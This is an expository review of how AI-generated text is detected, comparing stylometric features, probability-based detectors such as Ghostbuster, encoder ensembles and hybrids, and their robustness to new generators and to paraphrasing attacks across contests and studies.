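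A decision tree sorts texts through a series of yes-or-no tests, for instance whether a text has more than four participial clauses per 1,000 words and then whether it has any contractions. A random forest combines hundreds of trees, each trained on a random sample of the texts and limited to a random selection of features at each test, and classifies a text by majority vote. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones.

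Decision trees can use interactions between features, which a plain weighted sum cannot. For example, contractions are normal in a blog post but unusual in a journal article, so their value as evidence depends on the rest of the text.

### Probability features and Ghostbuster

Other features measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The mean log-probability is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens, and perplexity is e raised to minus that average. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16, the mean log-probability is −1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. A token's rank is its place in the model's list of predictions, ordered from most to least likely. Gehrmann and colleagues coloured tokens by rank for their students.

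AI text tends to have low perplexity, but perplexity alone makes a poor detector. In *Ghostbuster*, Verma, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier with perplexity as its only feature on student essays, news articles and stories written by people and by ChatGPT. Its F1 score was 81.5 out of 100, but fell to 49.0 when they trained it on essays and news and tested it on stories.

The Ghostbuster detector uses probabilities from four models, all weaker than ChatGPT. One is a unigram model, which uses only how common each word is, and another is a trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it. The other two, ada and davinci, are early versions of GPT-3. Each model assigns a probability to every token. Ghostbuster doesn't need probabilities from the model that wrote the text, so it can be used on text from chatbots whose owners keep these private.

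The method then searches for useful ways to combine the lists. Some operations merge two lists token by token, by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing or comparing them. Others reduce a list to one number, such as its mean, maximum or variance. Combining up to three lists gives 2,534 candidate features, and a selection procedure adds the most helpful ones one at a time. For news articles, it chose features such as the variance of ada minus davinci, which measures how much the gap between the two models' probabilities fluctuates over the text. A logistic regression then combines the chosen features with seven that Verma and colleagues designed by hand.

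Ghostbuster's F1 score across stories, news and essays was 99.0, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa's was 98.1. Six students who each tried to label 50 texts averaged 59% accuracy. The two classifiers differed more when Verma and colleagues trained them on two genres and tested them on the third. Ghostbuster scored between 95.3 and 97.9, while RoBERTa scored 95.7 on stories, 88.3 on news and 71.4 on essays. Ghostbuster's performance depended mostly on the GPT-3 probabilities. Without them, its overall score dropped to 88.2, and the seven hand-designed features alone scored 80.5.

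Ghostbuster also had weaknesses. It scored 92.2 on text from Claude, which was not in the training data, and it was unreliable below about 100 tokens. Its recall fell from 99% to 62% on text rewritten by Undetectable AI, a commercial service for evading detectors. It correctly labelled only 74.7% of 91 short English-exam essays by second-language writers as human. The perplexity-only classifier correctly labelled 13.2% and wrongly flagged the other 79 essays.

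### Which features differ most

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compares the grammar of human and AI text. The researchers took thousands of English texts in six genres, from academic articles to film and television scripts, and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave the first chunk to six language models and asked each for 500 more words in the same style. To control for topic and genre, they compared the models' text with the human's second chunk, counting 66 features from Biber's list in each.

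The table gives the human rate per 1,000 tokens for seven of them, and each model's rate as a multiple of it.

| Feature | Human rate | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, post-trained | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 5.3× | 2.6× | 1.0× |
| "That" clauses as subject ("the dog that bit me") | 2.1 | 2.6× | 1.7× | 0.7× |
| Nominalisations ("development") | 14.6 | 2.1× | 1.5× | 0.9× |
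| Paired words ("people and place") | 6.1 | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.0× |
| Passives without an agent ("the model was fitted") | 7.8 | 0.5× | 0.9× | 1.0× |
| Contractions | 18.1 | 0.6× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 0.2× | 0.4× | 1.1× |

Cohen's d is a standard measure of the size of such a difference. For paired texts, it is the average difference within each pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. For GPT-4o, d was 1.38 for participial clauses, 1.23 for nominalisations, 0.81 for paired words and 0.77 for "that" clauses. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1.38 means that GPT-4o used more participial clauses than the human in about nine pairs out of ten. Detection is harder than this suggests, because a detector is given only one text of the pair.

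The base version of Llama was close to the human rate on most features, so post-training probably causes much of the difference. Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre.

Reinhart and colleagues trained random forests to separate human text from each model's text, typically with 93% to 98% accuracy. Logistic regression was nearly as accurate on post-trained models but only about 75% accurate on base models. Base models therefore differ from people mainly in how they combine features, which a weighted sum of single features misses. A forest that chose among all seven sources attributed 9.8% of the human texts to a model. That error rate is far too high for use in schools, although it is probably high partly because six of the seven sources were AI.

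Later studies confirm the main pattern. According to *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), every model tested used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people did in every genre, except the Qwen models in creative writing. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier using Biber's features distinguished reports written by students, experts and language models with 99.46% accuracy. It attributed none of roughly 170 student reports to AI, though with so few reports the true rate of such errors could still be nearly 2%. All the reports were also of one kind, which makes them easier to classify.

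Studies disagree about whether AI text has a richer vocabulary than human text. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human peer reviews had a type-token ratio of 0.73, and those by 12 models had ratios between 0.57 and 0.70. But the human reviews averaged 155 words and the models' averages ranged from 194 to 516, so length could explain much of the gap. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found the opposite. They compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 by eight open-weight models. The AI texts' lexical diversity was on average two standard deviations higher, and their entropy was one standard deviation higher. Both features remained important when they controlled for length.

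One difference may be that thousands of AI texts resemble one another, even though a single one can be varied. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found a wider range of words and phrases in collections of human text than in collections of AI text. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in the large human collection. A detector that scores one text at a time can't measure this kind of repetition directly, though it can learn which phrases the models overuse.

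AI-edited text is harder to distinguish from human text than fully generated text is. Shan and colleagues' logistic regression on 14 features separated human text from fully generated text with an AUROC of 0.97, and from human text edited by a model with an AUROC of 0.80. Editing barely changed lexical diversity (d = 0.24) and slightly lowered entropy (d = −0.28). Its largest effect was to reduce the proportion of content words (d = −3.10). This seems to conflict with *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), in which even minimal AI edits raised the use of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The two studies used different editing models and may have counted words differently. Until the conflict is resolved, the proportion of content words is a poor guide to whether a model has edited a text.

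### Do newer models still write this way?

AI and human text still differ measurably, but some of the distinguishing features have changed, and a few have reversed. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared news writing by models from 2023 and 2025. In 2023, human sentences were 10% to 20% longer than the models'. By 2025, the models' sentences were 15% to 30% longer than human ones, and short sentences of up to 15 tokens had become 9 to 30 times rarer. A classifier that learned in 2023 to treat short sentences as a sign of AI would now mistake human text for AI text. Rudnicka and Juzek found that newer models tended to write shorter sentences than older ones in essays on social topics, so the reversal depends on the genre or the models.

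Researchers gave six models from 2026 the same prompts that an earlier group had given to six older models, and analysed the 150 most common words in the essays on health misinformation. The largest source of variation corresponded to the models' age. Older models favoured words like "individuals", "significant" and "promote", while newer ones favoured "because", "truth", "real" and "not". GPT-4o used "because" at a fifth of the human rate, but the word has become typical of newer models, at least compared with older ones.

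Contraction use also varies widely between models of the same age. GPT-3.5 used 120 contractions per million words, GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,236 and Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612, so no single threshold could work for all three.

The classifier that Shan and colleagues used was 99% accurate on text from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. On newer models, its accuracy fell to 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Lexical diversity was the most useful feature for Gemini 3 Flash but only the fourth most useful for GPT-5.4 Mini. At 79% accuracy, about one in five classifications is wrong, so a short list of general features is no longer an adequate detector by itself.

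Today's strongest models still have recognisable habits, as Desai and colleagues found when they asked chatbots to identify which company's model had written a text. According to the chatbots, OpenAI's models use curly quotation marks and omit the comma before the final "and" in a list, Google's mix curly and straight quotation marks, and Anthropic's put spaces around dashes. The chatbots also mentioned habits that are harder to count, such as Google's models stacking adjectives and Anthropic's ending stories quietly. Punctuation is the easiest of these habits to measure, but also the easiest to remove, because find-and-replace is enough.

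### The case for and against features

An advantage of stylometric features is that a classifier using them can be small. The one Shan and colleagues trained has 15 parameters, compared with about 125 million for RoBERTa. The smaller classifier can be trained on an ordinary laptop, and its size leaves it little capacity to memorise the topics of its training texts.

Stylometric features are also attractive because people can check reasons based on them. A student can verify and dispute the claim that "this essay has nine participial clauses per 1,000 words, and people usually write about two." SHAP highlights on an encoder's input are harder to dispute because they describe the detector rather than the essay. But a feature's weight in a classifier can be a poor guide to its importance. When Shan and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time and retrained, several features with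 large weights mattered little. Features overlap, so when one loses its information, the others can often supply it. A verifiable reason can also be a bad one, because many people use participial clauses often. Rudnicka and Juzek found that human writers differ from one another more than models do, so some people will probably write like a typical model.

The main weakness of a short list of features is that it captures only what researchers chose to measure, and its usefulness depends on the genre. When Reinhart and colleagues applied their random forests to scientific abstracts, half of them written by GPT-3.5, the accuracy of the forest trained on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 71%. The forests trained on base models did no better than chance. Scientific writing is hard to classify by features in general. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a regression on linguistic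 features reached an AUROC of only 0.65 at separating human scientific writing from text that models had produced or altered.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that style can show who wrote a text but not whether it is true. People's language often changes when they lie, but a language model's style stays the same, so honest and dishonest users of the same model produce text that looks alike.

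To test this, they had Grover, a model that writes news, add answers to questions about CNN articles, and people labelled each answer true or false. A detector fine-tuned on these labels was 71% accurate, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of this accuracy came from length, because longer answers had more chances to contain an error. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy was 62%. They also edited *New York Times* articles by adding and removing "not" and "no", which reversed the meaning of some statements without changing the style. With two such changes per article, the detector was 53% accurate, barely better than guessing.

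The same kind of detector was 95% accurate at telling whether a human article ended with a single machine-written sentence, and it failed only at judging whether text was true. It was a fine-tuned neural network with no hand-built features, so the objection applies equally to encoders. This failure hardly matters to a teacher who wants to know who wrote an essay, but it matters a great deal to a platform trying to stop false news, since many honest writers now use the same models as the liars. A volunteer who could look things up judged the CNN answers with an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for one who had only the text.

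## How are encoders and stylistic features combined, and does combining them help?

Combining classifiers reduces errors if the classifiers make different mistakes. If three detectors each label 80% of texts correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time: all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If the three detectors always fail on the same texts, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single detector.

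Two encoders fine-tuned on the same texts tend to share weaknesses, so it is attractive to combine an encoder with a classifier that uses different information, such as pronoun counts and sentence lengths. But adding a second encoder often helps too. Showing that style features caused an improvement therefore requires comparing the combined system with an equally large one that lacks them, and experiments often omit this comparison.

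### Four ways to combine two classifiers

Take an essay to which a fine-tuned encoder gives an AI probability of 0.95 and a classifier with stylometric features gives 0.30.

The simplest design is soft voting, which averages the classifiers' probabilities. The essay gets 0.625, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags it and one with a threshold of 0.7 does not. Soft voting needs no training, but it works badly if one classifier gives more extreme scores than the other. The encoders that Baidya and colleagues tested gave AI texts an average score of at least 0.999. If the style classifier never scores a text below 0.2, averaging its score with 0.999 always gives at least 0.5995, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the text whatever the style score. Majority voting, also called hard voting, counts labels and so needs at least three classifiers to be useful.

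In stacking, developers train a small classifier, called a combiner, on the outputs of the other classifiers. They often first convert each probability p into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The essay's logits are 2.94 from the encoder and −0.85 from the style classifier. If the combiner is a logistic regression with learned weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and no constant, the total is 0.8 × 2.94 − 0.5 × 0.85 = 1.93. The combined probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1.93), or about 0.87.

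Part of the rise from 0.625 to 0.87 comes from using logits. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, while 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7, so the encoder's evidence is much stronger. Weighting both logits at 0.5 would give 0.74. The rest of the rise comes from the learned weights, which reflect how reliable each classifier was on the texts that trained the combiner.

The combiner has to be trained on texts that are new to the encoder. After a few epochs, an encoder may label its own training texts almost perfectly, partly because it has memorised some of them. A combiner trained on these scores will learn to rely on the encoder and ignore the style classifier, even though the encoder might be right only 85% of the time on new texts. The usual remedy is to split the training texts into five parts, fine-tune an encoder on four of them, use it to score the fifth, and repeat for each part. Every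 text then has a score from an encoder that was not trained on it, and the combiner learns from those scores. This means fine-tuning the encoder five times, and usually once more on all the texts for the final detector.

Fusion joins the inputs instead of the scores. The developer appends the style features to the encoder's 768-number vector and trains one network on the combined list, which produces a single score. The features need rescaling first, since a word count of 1,500 would otherwise swamp the encoder's much smaller numbers. Fusion can learn interactions that stacking misses, for example that a feature is useful evidence in one genre but not in another. However, an encoder can fit the training texts so well by itself that little error remains for the features to correct, so the network barely learns to use them.

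A learned gate is a small network that decides, text by text, how much weight g to put on each classifier:

p = g × p_encoder + (1 − g) × p_style

For a long essay, the gate might output 0.9, giving a combined probability of 0.885. For a 40-word post with the same two scores, it might output 0.3, giving a combined probability of 0.495, just under a threshold of 0.5. Lekkala and colleagues used a related method, expert routing, to choose among several encoders. A gate learns how much weight to give each classifier from its training texts, so its weights have no sound basis for kinds of text absent from that training data.

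### The AuTexTification contest

Much of the evidence on these designs comes from AuTexTification 2023, a contest for detectors in English and Spanish. *Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023* (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2023) describes its dataset of more than 160,000 texts. The organisers cut human tweets, reviews, news articles, legal documents and how-to articles in two, had a language model continue each opening, and trimmed the human and AI continuations to about the same length. The generators were three versions of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and three of GPT-3, with between roughly 1 billion and 175 billion parameters. The texts averaged around 60 words.

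In the detection task, teams trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents without knowing that the test would consist of reviews and news. The English data had 33,845 training texts and 21,832 test texts, and the Spanish data had 32,062 and 20,129. In the attribution task, teams had to name which of the six models had written a text, and all five genres appeared in both training and test. Both tasks used macro-F1, on which guessing scores 50 in detection and about 17 in attribution.

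The organisers also gave 40 test texts in each language to five people, two of whom had helped build the collection. Most did about as well as guessing, and most did worse than guessing on news.

Thirty-six teams submitted 175 runs. A team from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona won in both languages with a system that combined an encoder with measures of predictability, word frequency and grammar. *Generative AI Text Classification using Ensemble LLM Approaches* (Abburi, Suesserman and colleagues, 2023) stacked several encoders without style features. *UPB at IberLEF-2023 AuTexTification* (Preda, Cercel and colleagues, 2023) also relied mostly on ensembles of encoders. *AI-Writing Detection Using an Ensemble of Transformers and Stylometric Features* (Mikros, Koursaris and colleagues, 2023) combined two encoders with a style classifier by majority vote. The table gives their detection scores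 alongside two of the organisers' baselines.

| System | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pompeu Fabra: encoder, predictability, word frequency, grammar | 80.9 | 70.8 |
| Abburi and colleagues: five stacked encoders | 73.3 | 64.9 |
| Preda and colleagues: best of three runs, two of them ensembles | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Baseline: logistic regression on word and letter sequences | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Mikros and colleagues: two encoders and a style classifier | 60.8 | – |
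| Baseline: one fine-tuned encoder | 57.1 | 68.5 |

The single encoder was DeBERTa-v3 for English and a Spanish RoBERTa for Spanish. In English it scored almost nine points below the simple word-and-letter classifier, while in Spanish it beat nearly every team. How hard an encoder baseline is to beat can therefore vary widely with the data.

The Spanish runner-up, from Alonso Simón, Gonzalo Gimeno and colleagues (2023), used no encoder. It was a linear classifier trained on hand-chosen features, and it scored 70.6, 0.2 points behind the winner. To check whether such gaps might be due to chance, the organisers recalculated the scores on 1,000 random resamples of the test texts. The English winner's lead over the next team was significant, but in Spanish the top two teams and the single encoder did not differ significantly.

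### How much comes from adding more models?

Abburi and colleagues improved detection by combining encoders, without using any style features. They fine-tuned five encoders on the English detection data, and these scored between 54.3 and 63.6. The best one started from OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. They then fed all five encoders' probabilities to a logistic regression, a random forest and two other standard classifiers, and combined the four classifiers' outputs by voting. This ensemble scored 73.3, which was 9.7 points above the best single encoder.

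The other gains were smaller. The ensemble beat its best encoder by 1.6 points in Spanish detection. It won the attribution task in both languages. It scored 62.5 in English, 3.2 points above its best encoder, and 65.4 in Spanish, 2.5 points above.

The large English gain may come partly from the threshold. According to Sarvazyan and colleagues, the entrants' systems tended to label too much text as AI, so a combiner that simply labelled less text as AI would have improved macro-F1 without distinguishing human from AI text any better. An AUROC would have settled this, but Abburi and colleagues do not report one. They also merged their validation texts into the training set for the final run and do not mention training the combiner on held-out predictions, so it may have learned to give the encoders too much weight.

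*Stacking the Odds* (Nguyen, Naing and Joshi, 2023) reports a similar benefit in a different competition. Its stack of several lightweight encoders reached 95.55% accuracy, higher than any of the encoders alone.

Style features have to add more than this kind of gain to show that they help, and the system that Mikros and colleagues entered shows how hard that is. They tested encoders and style classifiers separately and then in combination. The best combination was a majority vote between their two most accurate encoders and a classifier that used many groups of style features. The style classifier affects the vote only when the encoders disagree. If the encoders give the essay 0.95 and 0.80, they already form a majority, so the style classifier's 0.30 doesn't change the result.

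The vote scored 3.7 points more than the organisers' single encoder on English detection, but the second encoder might account for the whole gain. In English attribution, the vote scored 55.9 and the single encoder 60.4. *GenAI Content Detection Task 2* (2024), the overview of a later contest on student essays, cites this work as a success for majority voting. The official results are much weaker than that suggests, although the team finished above the median.

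### What did the winning system gain from its features?

*I've Seen Things You Machines Wouldn't Believe* (Przybyła, Duran-Silva and Egea-Gómez, 2023) describes the winning system, a fusion network that combines a 768-number RoBERTa vector with features from four versions of GPT-2. For each token in the text, each GPT-2 model provides the token's log-probability, the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and the entropy of its predictions, which measures their uncertainty.

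Ghostbuster, described above, reduces measurements like these to a few averages and variances. Przybyła and colleagues instead kept the whole sequence, up to 128 tokens long, and passed it to a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sequence in both directions while updating a running summary. A short run of very predictable words can therefore affect the score even if the text's average is ordinary. For each token, the best version also gave the BiLSTM the word's frequency in Google Books and whether a grammar checker would change it. A final layer classifies the text from the BiLSTM's 128-number summary and RoBERTa's 768 numbers.

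RoBERTa stayed frozen for the first five epochs while the new parts of the network trained at a learning rate of 0.001. The whole network then trained at a learning rate of 0.00002.

Przybyła and colleagues chose between versions by sorting the training texts into ten topics and testing each version on topics it had not trained on. Skurla, Macko and Simko later rebuilt the system and tested its parts on the contest's unseen genres (*Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, 2026). The table compares the results for English detection, as macro-F1 (0 to 1).

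| Version | New topics, original study | New genres, original entry | New genres, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 0.84 | – | 0.56 |
| Predictability alone | 0.85 | – | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa and predictability | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus word frequency and grammar | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Grammatical statistics alone | 0.74 | – | 0.41 |
| Grammatical statistics and predictability | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

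(In the replication column, the scores for RoBERTa alone and predictability alone come from one training run, and the others are averages of three.)

On new topics, RoBERTa combined with predictability scored eight points higher than predictability alone and nine points higher than RoBERTa alone. Adding word frequency and grammar gave no further gain. In the contest, these two features appeared to add seven points, and Przybyła and colleagues suggested that they might protect the system from overfitting. They concluded that every type of feature played an important role. But they entered only combined systems, so the contest results could not show how well each part would have done alone.

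Skurla and colleagues found that predictability alone did best. They got the same ordering when they ran the original team's published code, with predictability scoring 0.85 and the two combinations with RoBERTa scoring 0.60 and 0.70. Predictability alone also beat both combinations in Spanish. The seven-point gain from word frequency and grammar almost disappeared when they trained each version three times with different random starting points. The version with these features averaged 0.793, with a standard deviation of nearly eight points across runs, and the version without them averaged 0.788. The organisers' significance test could not have caught this because it resampled the test texts, which measures variation from the choice of texts but not from training.

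RoBERTa probably did harm because the final layer learned how much weight to give it from tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, where it was very accurate. When newer multilingual models replaced the old ones, the combined system scored 0.96 on held-out texts from those genres and 0.83 on the reviews and news. A stacked detector would have the same problem even if its developers used held-out predictions correctly, because the held-out texts would come from the training genres. In attribution, where the test genres also appeared in training, RoBERTa was more useful than predictability. In English, RoBERTa scored 0.57 alone, predictability scored 0.48, and the two together scored 0.58.

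These numbers deserve some caution because the combination of grammatical statistics and predictability scored 0.70 in the original contest and 0.88 in the replication, and nobody has explained the gap. Skurla and colleagues had to guess at some of the original features, and two of the Spanish language models were no longer available online. The original paper and its published code also differ on how the team split the data and when it stopped training. All six generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not carry over to current chatbots.

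Skurla and colleagues then added 26 style features, covering vocabulary richness, sentence length, repetition, readability, punctuation and the use of function words, hedges and similar markers. In English detection, they raised the macro-F1 of a random forest with only linguistic features from 0.409 to 0.427, which is still worse than guessing. When the forest also had the predictability scores, adding the 26 features raised macro-F1 by 0.002 to 0.010 across both languages and both tasks, which was less than the variation between runs in every case.

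They also shuffled each group of inputs among the texts to see how much the finished detector depended on it. Shuffling the predictability scores lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.299, while shuffling the measures of vocabulary richness, the most useful group of style features, lowered it by 0.035. Replacing the GPT-2 models with newer ones helped far more than adding style features, and raised the Spanish detection score from 0.78 to 0.87.

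Style features may help more with attribution than with detection. Skurla and colleagues built a stacked version in which a combiner received both the fusion network's probabilities and the linguistic features. With the original language models, it didn't improve detection in either language, but it improved attribution by 0.5 to 3 points. This makes sense if generators differ from one another more in fine details of style than in predictability.

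### Do features help most with short texts, little data or unfamiliar data?

A single tweet gives an encoder little text to work with, so adding features that summarise the tweet's style might help. Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023) report the best-known evidence for this in *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*. To simulate an attacker who takes over a trusted account and has a language model write its posts, they collected human tweets about vaccines, climate change and Covid-19, and fine-tuned four small generators (three sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-Neo) to write similar ones. They then assembled sequences of 1, 5, 10 or 20 tweets, with each sequence written entirely by people or by one generator.

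Their detector is a fusion network that joins a fine-tuned RoBERTa's vector to features such as word and sentence counts, punctuation counts, a readability score and a type-token ratio averaged over a moving window. Two layers compress the joined vector, and two more classify it. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of RoBERTa alone. The last row is for the *TweepFake* collection, which Fagni and colleagues built.

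| Test | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with features | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tweet | 80.7% | 87.5% | 6.8 | 35% |
| 5 tweets | 91.9% | 94.2% | 2.3 | 28% |
| 10 tweets | 92.7% | 96.1% | 3.4 | 47% |
| 20 tweets | 98.1% | 99.2% | 1.1 | 58% |
| *TweepFake* (1 tweet) | 89.6% | 91.1% | 1.5 | 14% |

Kumarage and colleagues conclude that features help most when the sequence is short. The gain in percentage points is largest there, but RoBERTa also made far more mistakes on single tweets, so there were more to correct. The features removed a larger share of the errors at 20 tweets than at one. They also added only 1.5 points on *TweepFake*, which consists entirely of single tweets. If shortness were the main reason features help, the gains on the two sets of single tweets should be similar.

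The comparison may also favour the combined system. It had extra layers that could improve on RoBERTa's own classification layer, and Kumarage and colleagues did not test those layers without the style features. Their RoBERTa and BERT accuracies for *TweepFake* are identical to the ones Fagni and colleagues published, so Kumarage and colleagues probably copied them instead of training their own versions. They report one accuracy per system and no measure of variation between runs. They built only 250 sequences of 20 tweets, so a gain of 1.1 points at that length is a handful of cases. Skurla and colleagues recall a warning from language modelling, where older LSTM networks matched newer designs once properly tuned.

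In the AuTexTification contest, where texts averaged about 60 words, the 26 style features added almost nothing to a detector that already had predictability scores. This is also evidence against the idea that style features are especially useful for short texts.

The evidence on small training sets is about features used in place of an encoder. Kumarage and colleagues also tried to find where in a sequence of 25 tweets a generator takes over from a person. Their method calculates each style feature for every tweet, then uses a standard algorithm to find sudden changes in each feature over the sequence. If at least 15% of the features change, the method reports a takeover and places it where the most features agree. It found the exact tweet 82% of the time and was within two tweets 89% of the time. A version that used the combined RoBERTa detector's score for each tweet, instead of the style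 features, found the exact tweet 80% of the time.

With 50 training sequences, the feature method was better than every alternative, including the combined detector, at telling whether a takeover had happened. The feature method has very few parameters to learn, so a small training set is enough. This result is a good reason to use features alone when labelled texts are scarce, but it doesn't show that adding them to an encoder helps.

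Features alone also did respectably in a much larger contest. *PetKaz at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024) describes a system that was 91% accurate on the test texts and placed 12th of 124 teams. A version that used stylometric features and a measure of how people and things recur from sentence to sentence, but no encoder vectors, roughly matched the official baseline.

The evidence supports adding probability features to detectors for unfamiliar genres, but gives much less support to adding counts of pronouns and punctuation. On the AuTexTification test genres, adding probability features raised RoBERTa's score from 0.56 to 0.79, while grammatical statistics alone scored below chance. Ghostbuster, which relies mostly on GPT-3's probabilities, also generalised better than RoBERTa to new genres.

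### Hybrids since 2025, and deliberate attacks

*IntegrityAI at GenAI Detection Task 2* (AL-Smadi, 2025) combined stylometric features with the ELECTRA encoder to detect AI-written academic essays. The English version scored an F1 of 99.7% and placed second out of 26 teams, and an Arabic version scored 98.4% and came first. These scores are for the complete systems, so measuring how much the stylometric features added would require a comparison with ELECTRA alone.

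*Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) combines a RoBERTa classifier with the zero-shot detector Binoculars and five text features, including the standard deviation of sentence length. It also notes that ensembles were popular in the main detection contest at a 2025 workshop, where the fourth-placed team combined RoBERTa with other encoders.

Much of this newer work aims instead to make detectors harder to evade by editing AI text. Stylistic features should help with this. An attacker who targets an encoder can try many small changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym or a letter for a lookalike, and keep the ones that lower the score. A few such swaps can change an encoder's output sharply but barely affect a text's average sentence length, so the attacker has to make larger changes to defeat both parts of a hybrid.

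*Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey by Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, describes an experiment comparing the robustness of neural and statistical features. Adding the statistical features made the detector harder to fool with attacks of the kind that usually target neural networks. The attacks that still succeeded against sturdier detectors produced lower-quality text, as measured by MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text.

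More recent attacks defeat both statistical methods and encoders. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) introduces NeuroStat, a hybrid of token-by-token statistics and an encoder-like representation of meaning, and tests older methods against eight kinds of attack. A RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.479 overall, and at an FPR of 5% it caught 3% of the AI texts, while flagging texts at random would catch 5%.

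Single statistics did little better, and some scored below chance. A method that scores texts by their likelihood under a language model had an AUROC of 0.628 on translated text. On "statistical hijacking" attacks its AUROC was 0.306, so it usually rated the human text as more likely to be AI. A method that uses token ranks showed the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.379 on translated text and 0.699 on hijacked text. A stacked detector with fixed weights can't suit both attacks, because a weight that helps on one hurts on the other. A gate could switch between the two statistics, but only if its training texts included both kinds of attack.

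## Does a detector recognise text from AI models it was not trained on?

Companies keep releasing new language models, so detectors encounter unfamiliar text even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested detectors on 20 model releases, training them each time on text from the same company's earlier models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught at least 85% of the AI texts for 18 of the releases, but only 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

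### How researchers test this

In a leave-one-generator-out test, researchers collect texts from several models, for example ten, train a detector on nine of them and test it on the tenth. They repeat this, leaving out a different model each time, until they have tested on all ten. The test simulates the situation of a developer who has broad training data and encounters one new model. The result depends heavily on which models are in the training set, because a detector trained on GPT-3 text has already been trained on a close relative of GPT-4.

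One way to test this is to train a detector for each generator and test it on text from every generator. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) did this with essays by GPT models and found that detection was fairly easy when the training and test essays came from the same model. To isolate the effect of the generator, everything else has to stay fixed. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), for example, takes a detector trained on abstracts by Llama 70B and tests it on abstracts by seven models, with separate tests for new prompts and new genres.

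The same kind of table works for any change in how a text was generated. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, used one to compare sampling rules. They generated text from GPT-2 with three sampling rules and fine-tuned a BERT detector on each kind. Half of the texts in every test were written by humans, so guessing would score 50%.

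| Detector trained on | Tested on top-k text | Tested on nucleus text | Tested on fully sampled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k text (k = 40) | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Nucleus text (96% of the probability) | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Fully sampled text | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Equal parts of all three | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

Each row shows how well one detector works across different kinds of test text, and each column shows which training texts prepare a detector for one kind of test text. The diagonal from the top left (90.1, 81.3, 81.7) holds the in-distribution scores, the ones usually quoted in advertisements. The top-k detector has the best score on its own kind of text and the worst on fully sampled text, while the nucleus detector never falls below 78%.

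The table is not symmetric. A detector trained on nucleus text gets 79.1% on top-k text, but one trained on top-k text gets only 57.1% on nucleus text. A score of 43.8% is below chance and means the detector flagged generated texts about 12 percentage points less often than human ones.

### The same model with different sampling settings

OpenAI's tests of its GPT-2 detector, described earlier, similarly found that detectors generalise well to other text when trained on nucleus samples but poorly when trained on top-k samples. Ippolito and colleagues trace this to word frequencies. For the first token of a text, top-k sampling put about 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, while in human text and under the other sampling rules the same share was spread over at least 1,100 tokens.

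They also varied the length of the texts from 2 to 192 tokens. On nucleus and fully sampled text, accuracy rose from 55% for the shortest texts to about 81% for the longest. On top-k text it already exceeded 80% at 16 tokens, partly because the texts were generated without a prompt. The first token of a top-k text was then always one of the same 40, so a detector could classify two-token texts with about 90% accuracy. When GPT-2 started from a single human-written word instead, accuracy at that length fell to about 65%.

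University students who had practised on ten examples were about 71% accurate on the longest texts. They did worst on top-k text, which was the easiest kind for the detectors. Sampling rules that avoid odd words, such as top-k, remove the mistakes that people notice but leave a statistical pattern that software can find.

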